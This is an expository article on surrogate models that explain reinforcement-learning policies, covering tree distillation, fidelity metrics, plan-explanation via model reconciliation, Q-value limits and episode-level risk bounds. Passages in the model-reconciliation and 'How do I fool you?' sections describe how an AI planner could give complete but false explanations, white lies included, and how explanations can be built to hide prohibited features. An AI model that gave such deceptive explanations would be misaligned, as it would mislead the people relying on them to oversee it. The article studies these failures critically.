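# Unfaithful surrogate explanations of learned policies and false reassurance

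## Learned policies and the simpler models used to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A neural network now usually encodes this rule, and people cannot read it as they would a list of instructions. Researchers therefore often explain a policy through a surrogate model, which is a small decision tree, a short program or a set of symbolic rules that they fit to the policy's behaviour and show to people in its place. The surrogate may produce the same actions on a different basis, or different actions in situations that the researchers did not sample. Readers may still come away with false reassurance, which is trust in the policy that the explanation produces but does not justify.

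### States, actions, rewards and weights

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) includes a toy task in which an agent drives a vehicle along a straight road with a wall at each end. The state consists of the vehicle's position, between 0 and 3, and its speed, between −0.1 and 0.1. The agent has two actions, accelerating slightly to the right (+0.001) or to the left (−0.001). After each action, it receives a reward that depends on the speed. Hitting a wall brings a reward or penalty set for that wall and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the agent seeks a policy with the highest average return. Many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight, and this task multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each further step. If both walls carry a penalty of 100 points, the best policy moves the vehicle back and forth around the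 middle of the road.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) uses the standard notation, in which a task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A deterministic policy is a function $\pi(s) = a$ from states to actions.

A table can serve as the policy when the state is just two numbers, but not when it comes from camera images or a robot's joints. In those cases, the policy is a neural network. It takes the numbers describing the state, multiplies and combines them through several layers using its weights, and outputs a score for each action. Training adjusts the weights until the return is high.

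Even a very small policy of this kind is hard to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints one in full for Mountain Car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy is just nine numbers, with no layers. The score for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575; two similar lines score coasting and pushing right, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. If the car is at position −0.5 and rolling left at 0.02, left scores 0.71 and right scores 0.27. If it is rolling right at 0.01 instead, right scores 0.52 and left scores −0.22. In both states the policy pushes the way the car is already moving, which is a sensible way to get out of the valley. But a reader has to try states to find this out, because the coefficient −30.830 matters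 only in combination with the other eight numbers.

Neural networks commonly have several thousand parameters that interact non-linearly (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*), and people struggle with far fewer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can know every weight and compute the output for any input, yet still not understand the network. To understand it, they first have to discover the variables that matter in its computation, which are generally not single neurons or parameters.

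### How to fit a surrogate

The idea of explaining a network without examining its weights dates from the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm queries a trained classifier network with inputs, including made-up ones, and grows a decision tree that reproduces the network's answers. Researchers later did the same with reinforcement learning policies. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) gave the practice its name in that field. Distillation trains a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a trained one, the teacher. The student in that paper was a neural network made smaller for efficiency and was no easier to read than its teacher, whereas the students that serve as explanations are trees and programs.

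In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train a decision tree to copy networks that steer small groups of drones. The drones exchange messages while they look for targets on a grid. Farooq and Iqbal run the networks for 1,000 episodes and record 100,000 pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the network chose in it. Nobody labels the actions as good or bad. The network's choice counts as the correct answer because the tree is meant to copy it.

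The states used to train the student depend on which policy chooses the actions while they are collected. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the teacher chooses, so the student is trained only on states that the teacher reaches. A student that makes one mistake can then land in a state unlike any in its training examples. DAgger starts the same way but then lets the student act, records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reached, adds those pairs to the training data and fits the student again. Kohler and colleagues found that behaviour cloning produced clearly worse students in the classic control and simulated robot tasks where they compared the two. A further variant gives more weight to states in which the worst available action would lose the most reward.

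The next step is to choose the features that the tree will use to describe a state. The drones' raw observations are 14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing, and Farooq and Iqbal found these insufficient for a close copy. They designed 50 features instead, including the distance to the nearest target, the number of neighbours within radio range and the codes of recent messages. This human choice limits every explanation that follows. If the network responds to something that the 50 features do not capture, alone or in combination, the tree cannot include it. Bewley and Lawry assume that each number in the state already has a plain meaning, and concede that this bypasses a challenging part of the work.

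The usual algorithm for building the tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It starts with all the recorded pairs in one group and finds the single test, comparing one feature with one threshold, that best separates them by action. For discrete actions, the best test is the one that most reduces Gini impurity, $G = \sum_a p_a(1-p_a)$, where $p_a$ is the share of pairs in the group with action $a$. Suppose 100 pairs from the road contain 60 accelerations to the right and 40 to the left. Their impurity is 0.48. A test on speed might split them into 50 pairs that are all "right" (impurity 0) and 50 with 10 "right" and 40 "left" (impurity 0.32). The average impurity is now 0.16, a drop of 0.32, and if no other test does better, this one goes at the top of the tree. CART then splits each half in the same way until it reaches some limit on depth or size. Each final group, called a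 leaf, is assigned its most common action.

The limit greatly affects whether anyone can read the result. The drone trees at depth 15 have about 1,800 internal nodes each. A person can follow a single decision through at most 15 tests, but can hardly follow the whole policy. TREPAN's trees had at most 15 internal nodes in total. Mern and colleagues call balancing fidelity to the policy against readability a major challenge for the approach.

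### Fidelity and faithfulness

The last step is to check the copy on pairs that played no part in fitting it; Farooq and Iqbal set aside 20,000. Fidelity is the share of them on which surrogate and policy choose the same action:

$$\text{Fidelity}(\hat{\pi}, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}(x) = \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the surrogate, $\pi$ is the policy and $D_{\text{val}}$ is the set of held-out states. The bracket equals 1 when their actions match and 0 when they don't. Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous, as with a throttle, and *ORCAID* (2026) instead uses the mean squared error on test data.

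The fidelity formula counts every held-out state equally, however serious a mismatch there would be. Fidelity therefore depends on the state distribution, meaning how often each state occurs when a given policy is running. If 20 of the 20,000 held-out states are near-collisions, a tree could disagree with the policy on all 20 and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of fidelity.

Fidelity also differs from doing the task well. Craven and Shavlik scored the two separately. Their tree for a heart-disease data set agreed with the network it explained on 94.1% of test cases and was right on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Similarly, in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one surrogate copied 82.9% of a policy's choices in the game Ms. Pac-Man but played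 badly.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the policy's choice, but the literature uses the term inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) generally defines faithfulness as closeness of approximation wherever an explanation can simulate the model's output, which makes it the same as fidelity. Work on language models tends to be stricter. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the true reasoning process behind a prediction, and argues that existing tests don't measure this because they only check whether outputs are consistent with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes every measure of faithfulness as a proxy, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

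Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish most sharply between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Matching outputs are not enough for the latter if the algorithms differ. This standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding for a tree, which has no layers to compare. But it highlights that CART fits a tree without using the network's internal activations, so nothing in the procedure rewards the tree for computing its outputs the way the network does.

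A tree can have perfect fidelity to a network on the recorded episodes and still give the wrong reason for its actions. Suppose that in all of those episodes, a drone that comes close to another also sends message 7. The network might turn away because of the message, while the tree splits on distance. The error would stay hidden until a drone with a broken radio came close and the network didn't turn away.

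The road task has a milder case of this. For one state, Bewley and Lawry derive from their tree the explanation that the vehicle accelerates right "because" its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. The policy came from dynamic programming, which computes the best action for each cell of a grid by comparing future rewards. Those position and speed ranges are the edges of a leaf in the tree, and they mark only where that comparison kept giving the same result. The explanation may be an excellent description of where the vehicle accelerates right, but it doesn't give the policy's reason for choosing that action.

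### Surrogates of the policy and surrogates of the task

Most surrogates imitate the policy. Saulières calls such a model an "interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy" and, in a literature search that ends in 2024, lists 17 works that use decision trees, 9 that use graphs, 5 that use programs, and 2 each for rules and equations. Programs are found by search. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) train a network to drive a simulated racing car, then search for the program, in a small purpose-built language, whose behaviour is closest to the network's. Some of the graphs are finite-state machines. These suit policies with memory because the machine has a limited number of internal states, each with its own action, and moves between them according to what the agent observes.

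Other surrogates describe the task the policy acts in. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) approximates the task with a symbolic model that lists each action's preconditions (what must hold before the action is possible), effects and cost. For example, opening a door might require a key and cost one step. The method needs only the ability to sample experiences from the task. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) estimate a similar description by querying the agent. Some planning agents compute their plans from exactly such a description, their explicit agent model, so the explanation and the plan come from the same source. A neural policy typically has no such description inside it, so a fitted model can correctly state that the door requires the key without showing whether the key influenced the network's choice.

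TripleTree falls between the two kinds, although Saulières classifies it as a surrogate of the task. It changes CART's splitting criterion so that each leaf groups states with similar actions, future rewards and upcoming changes in state. Putting all the weight on the action makes the tree an ordinary copy of the policy, while putting it all on the change in state makes it a model of the environment's dynamics.

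Bewley and Lawry also tried the method on a deep reinforcement learning agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. From 100,000 observations they grew a tree with 450 leaves. The tree suggested that the craft swings wider when it comes in from the right and sometimes misses the landing zone, even though the task is symmetrical. That is useful to know about a policy with a high return, but the misses appeared in trajectories simulated from the tree, so they still need to be checked against the policy itself.

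### Trust, and three questions about it

Surrogates can be used to find faults, but researchers often say their purpose is to build confidence in a system. Craven and Shavlik wrote that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions if they are to be confident in it. Mern and colleagues want operators to trust a policy's recommendations in tasks where errors are serious. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers its tree programs "to increase alignment and trust". Bewley and Lawry accept that analysis from outside the black box is "inherently limited", but argue that it can serve the practical goals of explainable AI, including "building trust among human stakeholders and validating the performance of safety-critical systems".

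In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out that even when performance and fidelity are reasonable, people see an approximation, not the original policy, and that a student model trained only on the teacher policy's runs may fail in novel situations. They add that plausible natural-language explanations produced after the fact may increase trust, but that this trust is unfounded unless something ties the explanation to the agent's actual decision process.

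Someone who reads that a drone turned back because a neighbour came within two cells might want to know three things: whether the surrogate chooses the same actions as the policy, including in states that nobody recorded; whether it gives the policy's real reasons; and whether the policy is correct, so that turning back at two cells is soon enough. A tree can match every recorded action and still give the wrong reason, as with message 7. Even if the tree gets both the actions and the reason right, the policy may turn the drone back too late.

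## What an explanation guarantees when the agent plans with an explicit model

An agent that plans with an explicit model needs no surrogate, because an explanation can quote the model. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) worked out what such an explanation has to contain. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple.

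### Plans, costs and two different models

The model lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and each available action with its preconditions, effects and cost. For Fetch, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and its effect is that the robot is in the new place and no longer in the old one. Tucking has no preconditions and makes two facts true, because the torso goes down along with the arm. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The cost of a plan $p$ in a model $M$ is

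$$C(p, M) = \sum_{a \in p} c_a \ \text{ if } p \text{ reaches the goal in } M, \text{ and } \infty \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of action $a$. The optimal plan is the cheapest one. To carry a block across the room, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down.

Someone who doesn't know that the arm must be tucked would think one action in this plan is wasted. Earlier systems would have justified the plan within the planner's own model. According to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up study with the same main title, this mostly helped expert users with debugging. Chakraborti and colleagues instead compare the robot's model with the user's and look for corrections that make the robot's plan optimal in the user's model too, which they call model reconciliation. For Fetch, it is enough to add that moving requires a tucked arm.

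Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine from a store to a ward. Corridor A carries a penalty of 5 points and corridor B a penalty of 7, and the robot takes B. The user believes that A is clear, so in the user's model the robot wastes 2 points. The robot's model includes the fact that A is blocked. Once the user adds this fact, the plan through A no longer reaches the ward, so its penalty becomes infinite and B is optimal in the user's model too. Anyone can check the comparison on paper and walk to corridor A to see whether it is blocked.

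Now there is also a corridor C, which costs 6. In the robot's model, C is open but requires a badge, and fetching the badge costs another 4. The user thinks C is closed for cleaning and has never heard of the badge. The two models now differ in three facts, and the route the user expects depends on which of these facts the user has corrected.

| Corrections to the user's model | Cheapest route in that model |
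|---|---|
| None | A, at 5 |
| A is blocked | B, at 7 |
| A is blocked; C is open | C, at 6 |
| A is blocked; C requires a badge | B, at 7 |
| All three | B, at 7 (C now costs 10) |

An explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the user's corrected model. "A is blocked" is complete, and it is also minimal because no shorter explanation is complete. But it is no longer complete if the user later hears that the cleaners have left corridor C. A monotonic explanation remains complete whichever of the other differences between the models the user learns about afterwards. The shortest monotonic explanation here is "A is blocked and C requires a badge".

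Chakraborti and colleagues also consider two simpler methods. Listing every difference between the models always gives a complete explanation, but the list can be very long. Listing only the differences about actions in the plan is shorter, but it can omit the difference the user needs to know. The robot and the user agree about corridor B, so this method would give the user nothing.

A minimal explanation can leave false beliefs in place. After hearing "A is blocked", the user still thinks C is closed. Chakraborti and colleagues see this as useful, and compare it to teaching Newtonian physics before relativity. The same plan may also have several minimal explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

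Finding a minimal explanation requires a search that starts from the user's model, makes one correction at a time and checks whether the plan has become optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard planning problems, with simulated users whose models lacked randomly chosen preconditions and effects. In the BlocksWorld problems, where the models differed in 10 places, two or three corrections were enough. But the search for one problem took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks. On two delivery problems it returned 3 corrections although the shortest complete explanation had 5, so its explanations can't have been complete.

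### What the user can rely on

The explanation comes from the model that produced the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues enforce this by allowing only corrections that agree with the planner's model. If the robot explains that A is blocked, the planner had that fact available when it ruled out A.

Even so, a fact can be in the model without the plan depending on it. If corridor A were blocked and also had a locked door the robot had no key for, either fact would explain the detour to the user, but removing just one of them from the robot's model would leave the plan unchanged. An explanation that cited only one would be true and would draw on the right model, but it would present one of two sufficient reasons as the only one.

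The user can also check the plan against the model by going through the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold, applying its effects, and seeing whether the goal holds at the end. A program can do this without sampled situations or held-out data. Checking that the plan is optimal takes more work because it means solving the planning problem again.

The planner can use the same model to answer questions about a foil, meaning an alternative the user proposes to what the agent did. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. "Why not C?" becomes "find the best plan that goes through C", and the planner returns one that fetches the badge and costs 10. The user can compare 10 with 7 and see where the extra cost arises. This approach doesn't depend on correcting the user's model,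 whereas model reconciliation requires knowing what the user believes.

After a complete explanation, the robot's plan is at least as good as every alternative in the corrected model, including those the user didn't mention. After an approximate explanation, a better alternative may remain, as in the delivery problems where the faster algorithm stopped at 3 corrections.

### Where the guarantees stop

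These guarantees hold relative to the model, which may be wrong about the world. If someone cleared corridor A an hour ago and the model still lists it as blocked, "A is blocked" is a complete explanation and faithful to the model, but the robot takes an unnecessary detour. The user at least knows which fact to check. Omissions from the model are harder to find. If the trolley's noise in corridor B wakes patients and the model doesn't account for noise, the planner will prove that B is optimal, and no explanation will mention the patients.

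In practice, robots and their users often disagree about the current situation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that robots with perception systems keep updating their picture of the world, so it can diverge from the user's. Either may be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in principle, since the user may respond to an explanation by correcting the robot's model.

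Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the robot has the user's model in the same format as its own, and that the user can find an optimal plan as well as the planner can. The assistive-robotics paper calls the first assumption unrealistic, because nobody wants to write out their entire mental model for a robot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work that produces explanations to fit several possible user models, but this too covers only optimal plans in classical planning, where actions change facts in discrete steps. Optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which also have continuously changing quantities such as battery charge. No algorithm can solve every case, so a guarantee that depends on comparing a plan with the optimum can't extend to these systems in general.

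An explanation can also be complete without being honest. A robot that claimed "B costs only 4" would make B optimal in the user's model just as well as one that reported the obstruction in A. Only the rule that corrections must agree with the planner's model excludes the false version, and Chakraborti and colleagues note at the end of their paper that a planner without this rule could deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example from a search of a building after an earthquake, in which rubble in several places forces one team member to take a roundabout route. A truthful explanation has to list all the rubble, whereas the false claim that a particular door is blocked explains the whole route by itself.

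They asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, what they thought of such behaviour. Some participants imagined two human teammates, some judged a robot's behaviour towards a human, and some imagined having a robot as their own teammate. About 60% of the last group approved of telling the robot the white lie.

Another question is closer to the problem of surrogates. This time the explanation was accurate (two parts of the building had no connection in the upper part of the map), but participants learned that the explainer hadn't used this fact when planning. Among those who imagined two humans, only 15% objected and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. These opinions about an imagined situation don't show how people would act on such an explanation, but they suggest that many people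 will accept a true explanation even if they know it wasn't the real reason.

### What a policy learned without a model leaves out

Most of these guarantees disappear when an agent learns by trial and error without a written model. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a table of Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-scoring action from then on. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry towards the reward $r$ that it has just received plus the discounted score of the next state $s'$:

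$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is the discount. The next state enters the formula only through its score, and the table does not record which state it was.

After training, the hospital robot's table might contain −7 for corridor B and −30 for corridor A. The robot takes B because −7 is higher. This explanation is true, but the user can't learn from it what is wrong with A. The table has no entry for "A is blocked" and no preconditions to check one by one. A user who asks about a foil gets only a number, and the comparison is only as good as the estimates. Fitting a symbolic model afterwards doesn't change how the robot chose.

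In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield ask what outcome an agent is trying to bring about when it chooses an action, a more modest question than what its full reason was. They represent this outcome by the future states the agent expects to visit, and they prove that Q-values do not in general determine it.

Someone who sees only an agent's Q-table cannot tell whether the agent was pursuing a certain reward or taking a gamble. Suppose an action always leads to a room worth 5 points in one task, but in a second task it leads to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the action's Q-value is 5 in both tasks, and every other entry in the table can be the same too.

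A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published review that the proof gives a single counterexample. It therefore shows only that recovering the outcome is not always possible, rather than never possible. The reviewer is right, but this does not refute the theorem as stated in the abstract, that "general methods for post-hoc explanations of this nature are impossible", because one counterexample is enough to rule out a method that works for every task.

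The theorem matters most for tasks with uncertain results. If an action always has the same result, the rewards are known, the Q-values are exact and no two states have the same value, the outcome can be recovered from the Q-values. Subtracting the reward from $Q(s,a)$ and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the value of the next state, which identifies that state. Repeating the calculation recovers the whole path. When chance affects the result, many different mixtures of outcomes can have the same average, as with the two rooms, even if no two states have the same value.

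### Recording the outcome during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield propose to save the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-table they keep a belief map $H(s,a)$, which records how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits counting less. The rule for updating it has the same form as the one for Q-values:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big]$$

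The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state-action pair, and $a^*$ is the best-scoring action in the next state. In the room example, one map would contain a full visit to the room worth 5, and the other map would contain half a visit to each of the rooms worth 10 and 0.

The map is guaranteed to fit the Q-values if both tables start at zero and are updated together, and if each state-action pair has a fixed reward. Multiplying every expected visit by its reward and summing the results then gives exactly $Q(s,a)$ after every update, because the two update rules perform the same operation on different quantities. For the gamble, half a visit times 10 plus half a visit times 0 makes 5. This restores part of what an explicit model offers, because the explanation and the value that determined the choice come from the same calculations. The user can also compare the maps for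 corridors A and B, which gives a limited answer to a foil.

The tables quickly become large. A task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, but its belief maps have 9 million entries. A neural network can estimate the maps instead, but this loses the guarantee, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its estimates for others, and these changes can differ between the maps and the Q-values. Another reviewer said that Yau, Russell and Hadfield should have tested whether the approach works for large tasks and what could go wrong there.

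The reviewer who questioned the proof also asked what belief maps add to simply running the policy forward and recording where it goes. That depends on whether the agent's experience matches the world it now acts in. Suppose corridor B was clear throughout training but someone has since locked it. A simulation of the current building would correctly predict that the robot gets stuck at the door. The belief map would still show it reaching the ward, which explains why it chose that corridor. In their response to the reviews, Yau, Russell and Hadfield constructed such a case, but the reviewer wanted evidence that it matters in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarises the decision, also criticised the paper for not saying clearly from the start that it assumes a mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment.

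An agent can also expect an outcome that it doesn't intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that same outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. A robot surgeon may operate knowing that the patient could die. Withholding surgery would not become just as good if the patient were certain to die that way too, so the surgeon did not intend the death. A belief map would include both the recovery and the death, weighted by likelihood, but would not show which one the surgeon intended.

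### Information that a network may hold

The theorem concerns what can be recovered from Q-values, but a neural network's internal activations may contain more information. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no explicit model of the game it played, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to predict for each square whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, which suggests that the network represents its future moves.

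Bush and colleagues then tested whether these representations affect the network's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and altered the activations so that they represented the long one. When they altered the last layer, the network solved 98.8% of these levels by the long path, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors of similar size. For levels where a box could take a long or a short route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is better evidence about the reasons for an action than any match between outputs, because changing the supposed reason changed the action in the predicted way. However, the evidence comes mainly from one game, and from a type of network that runs several rounds of computation before each move. The researchers also had to guess in advance which concepts to look for.

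A policy's choices can reveal a model even when nobody has access to the activations, provided that the agent can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that take a goal as part of their input. Their procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. A competent agent goes for the goal that it is more likely to achieve, so its choices carry information about how likely each result is. By repeating this with different goals, the procedure estimates the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

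$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with no shortfall, the bound is 0.71 if $n$ is 2, which is of little use, and 0.1 if $n$ is 51.

This doesn't contradict the theorem by Yau, Russell and Hadfield, because the hospital robot learned one delivery task and can't respond to a long series of other goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only known to be good at achieving immediate results, its policy gives no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their main result to agents that don't see the full state or that choose partly at random. *World Models in Pieces*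 (2026) points out that real agents are better at some goals than at others, so the original theorem doesn't directly show which parts of the environment an agent models accurately.

Richens and colleagues say that even when the procedure works, it recovers the environment's actual dynamics and does not show that the agent plans with such a model. To recover the agent's own model, we must also assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it. This assumption is unnecessary for an explicit planner, because it computed the route through corridor B from the same model that contains "A is blocked".

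## What agreement between a surrogate and a policy can prove

A surrogate fitted to a neural policy plays no part in choosing the actions. The evidence for it is its agreement with the policy in the states that researchers have checked, and even perfect agreement there does not show why the policy chose those actions. A level of agreement that sounds high for a single decision can also be far too low for a whole episode.

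### Perfect agreement for the wrong reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model on every input that occurs and still mislead. They study classifiers, which assign a label to an input, but a policy that assigns an action to a state is the same kind of function. They divide input features into desired ones, which users want the model to rely on, prohibited ones, which users want it to ignore, and ones that users don't mind either way. In their simple model of trust, users accept a classifier if its explanation has high enough fidelity, includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones. Such an explanation is potentially misleading if users would reject the classifier once they saw which features it uses.

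Their first theorem is that a potentially misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. The proof is an example in which the input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, varies at random around zero, and the second, $x_2$, always equals it. Users want the classifier to rely on $x_1$ and to ignore $x_2$. The classifier $B$ and its explanation $E$ are

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \geq 0], \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \geq 0].$$

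Their outputs always match because the two numbers always match. The correct label in the example also depends on whether $x_2$ is at least 0, so the classifier never makes a mistake, and testing its accuracy would not expose the problem either.

The hospital robot could have the same problem. Suppose it learned its policy by trial and error, and a warning lamp at the entrance to corridor A was on exactly when A was blocked throughout training. The network responds to the lamp, while the tree tests whether A is blocked.

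| Corridor A | Lamp | Network takes | Tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Off | A | A |
| Blocked | On | B | B |
| Blocked | Off | A | B |
| Clear | On | B | A |

Only the first two rows occur in training, so the tree's fidelity is 100% no matter how many episodes the researchers record. A nurse who has read the tree will expect the robot to avoid an obstruction, but if the bulb burns out while A is blocked, the robot will drive into A.

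The procedure for fitting the tree does not reliably select the test that the policy uses. The tests "is the lamp on?" and "is A blocked?" divide the recorded states into the same two groups, so they reduce Gini impurity by the same amount, and the order in which the program tries them may decide which one the tree uses.

While the two features always occur together, no fidelity score can rule out that a surrogate gives the wrong reason. This doesn't mean that surrogates with high fidelity usually do. The tree might have tested the lamp, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

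Real features seldom match perfectly, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers approximate matches. It starts from the best classifier that uses only features users accept. The restriction error is the share of inputs on which this acceptable classifier differs from the real one, and it is small when the permitted features carry nearly the same information as the prohibited ones. An explanation of the acceptable classifier may also lose fidelity if it can use only acceptable features. (The paper prints this loss with the wrong sign, but the theorem holds for the corrected definition.) A potentially misleading explanation exists if the error of the best explanation of the real classifier, with no limit on features, plus the loss in fidelity and twice the restriction error, is no larger than the error users tolerate.

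Suppose the lamp is wrong in 1% of recorded states, so that an acceptable network, one that relies on the obstruction itself, would differ from the real network in 1% of them. Suppose also that the best tree, with or without the lamp, disagrees with the real network in 0.5% of states, and that a tree can copy the acceptable network equally well without the lamp. Then some tree that leaves out the lamp disagrees with the real network in at most 0.5% + 2 × 1% = 2.5% of states. A user who is satisfied with 97% fidelity would accept it. In the bail decisions that Lakkaraju and Bastani studied, features such as a postcode can stand in for race. Most of the law students who saw an explanation that left out race and gender trusted a classifier that used both.

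### From one decision to a whole episode

Fidelity is a rate per decision, whereas an operator usually wants to know about a whole episode, such as whether the drone will collide before it finishes its task. Suppose that researchers have established how often a tree would collide. Farooq and Iqbal state a bound on how much more often the network could do so:

$$p_{\pi} \leq p_{\hat{\pi}} + H\varepsilon$$

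Here $p_{\pi}$ and $p_{\hat{\pi}}$ are the probabilities of a collision during an episode under the network and the tree, $H$ is the horizon (the number of steps in an episode), and $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate (1 minus fidelity).

They give no proof, but the argument is short. We can simulate two episodes with the same starting state and the same random numbers, letting the network choose the actions in one and the tree in the other. Chance events turn out the same way as long as the actions are the same, so the episodes are identical until the first state in which the network and the tree disagree. If the network collides and the tree doesn't, they must have disagreed earlier. So $p_{\pi}$ exceeds $p_{\hat{\pi}}$ by at most $\rho$, the probability that an episode contains a disagreement. This is at most the sum of the probabilities of a disagreement at each step from 1 to $H$,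 which is $H\varepsilon$.

Mathematicians call this pairing of two random processes a coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses one to compare two policies, and separates episodes according to whether the policies have agreed at every earlier step. It assumes that the probability of disagreement is below some limit in every state. This works for policies that choose partly at random, but a deterministic tree and a deterministic network either agree in a state or don't, so the useful quantity for them is the average rate of disagreement over states.

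The average has to cover complete episodes that start the way real ones will, with every time step counting equally. Either the network or the tree may choose the actions in these episodes. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that $\rho$ is the same in both cases if the teacher is deterministic, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The average rate $\varepsilon$ may differ between the two sets of episodes, but either value gives a valid bound. The bound doesn't hold for a rate measured on invented states or with a different mixture of starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones uniformly at random and warn that their guarantees don't cover other starts, such as drones that begin close together.

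At 99% fidelity over 100 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no probability can be greater than 1. To limit the added risk to 1 percentage point over the same 100 steps, the tree would need a fidelity of 99.99%. For the drones, with 97.9% fidelity and 200 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 4.2, and Farooq and Iqbal call the bound "vacuous". For a team of five drones, the added term could be as high as 21, because the two simulations diverge as soon as any one drone disagrees with its tree.

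### Counting episodes with a disagreement

$H\varepsilon$ is the average number of disagreements per episode, but fidelity doesn't determine how they are spread across episodes. At 99% fidelity over 100 steps, the average is one. If disagreements were independent from step to step, about 37% of episodes ($0.99^{100}$) would contain none. But every episode might contain exactly one, or the surrogate might disagree at every step of one episode in a hundred and agree throughout the other 99.

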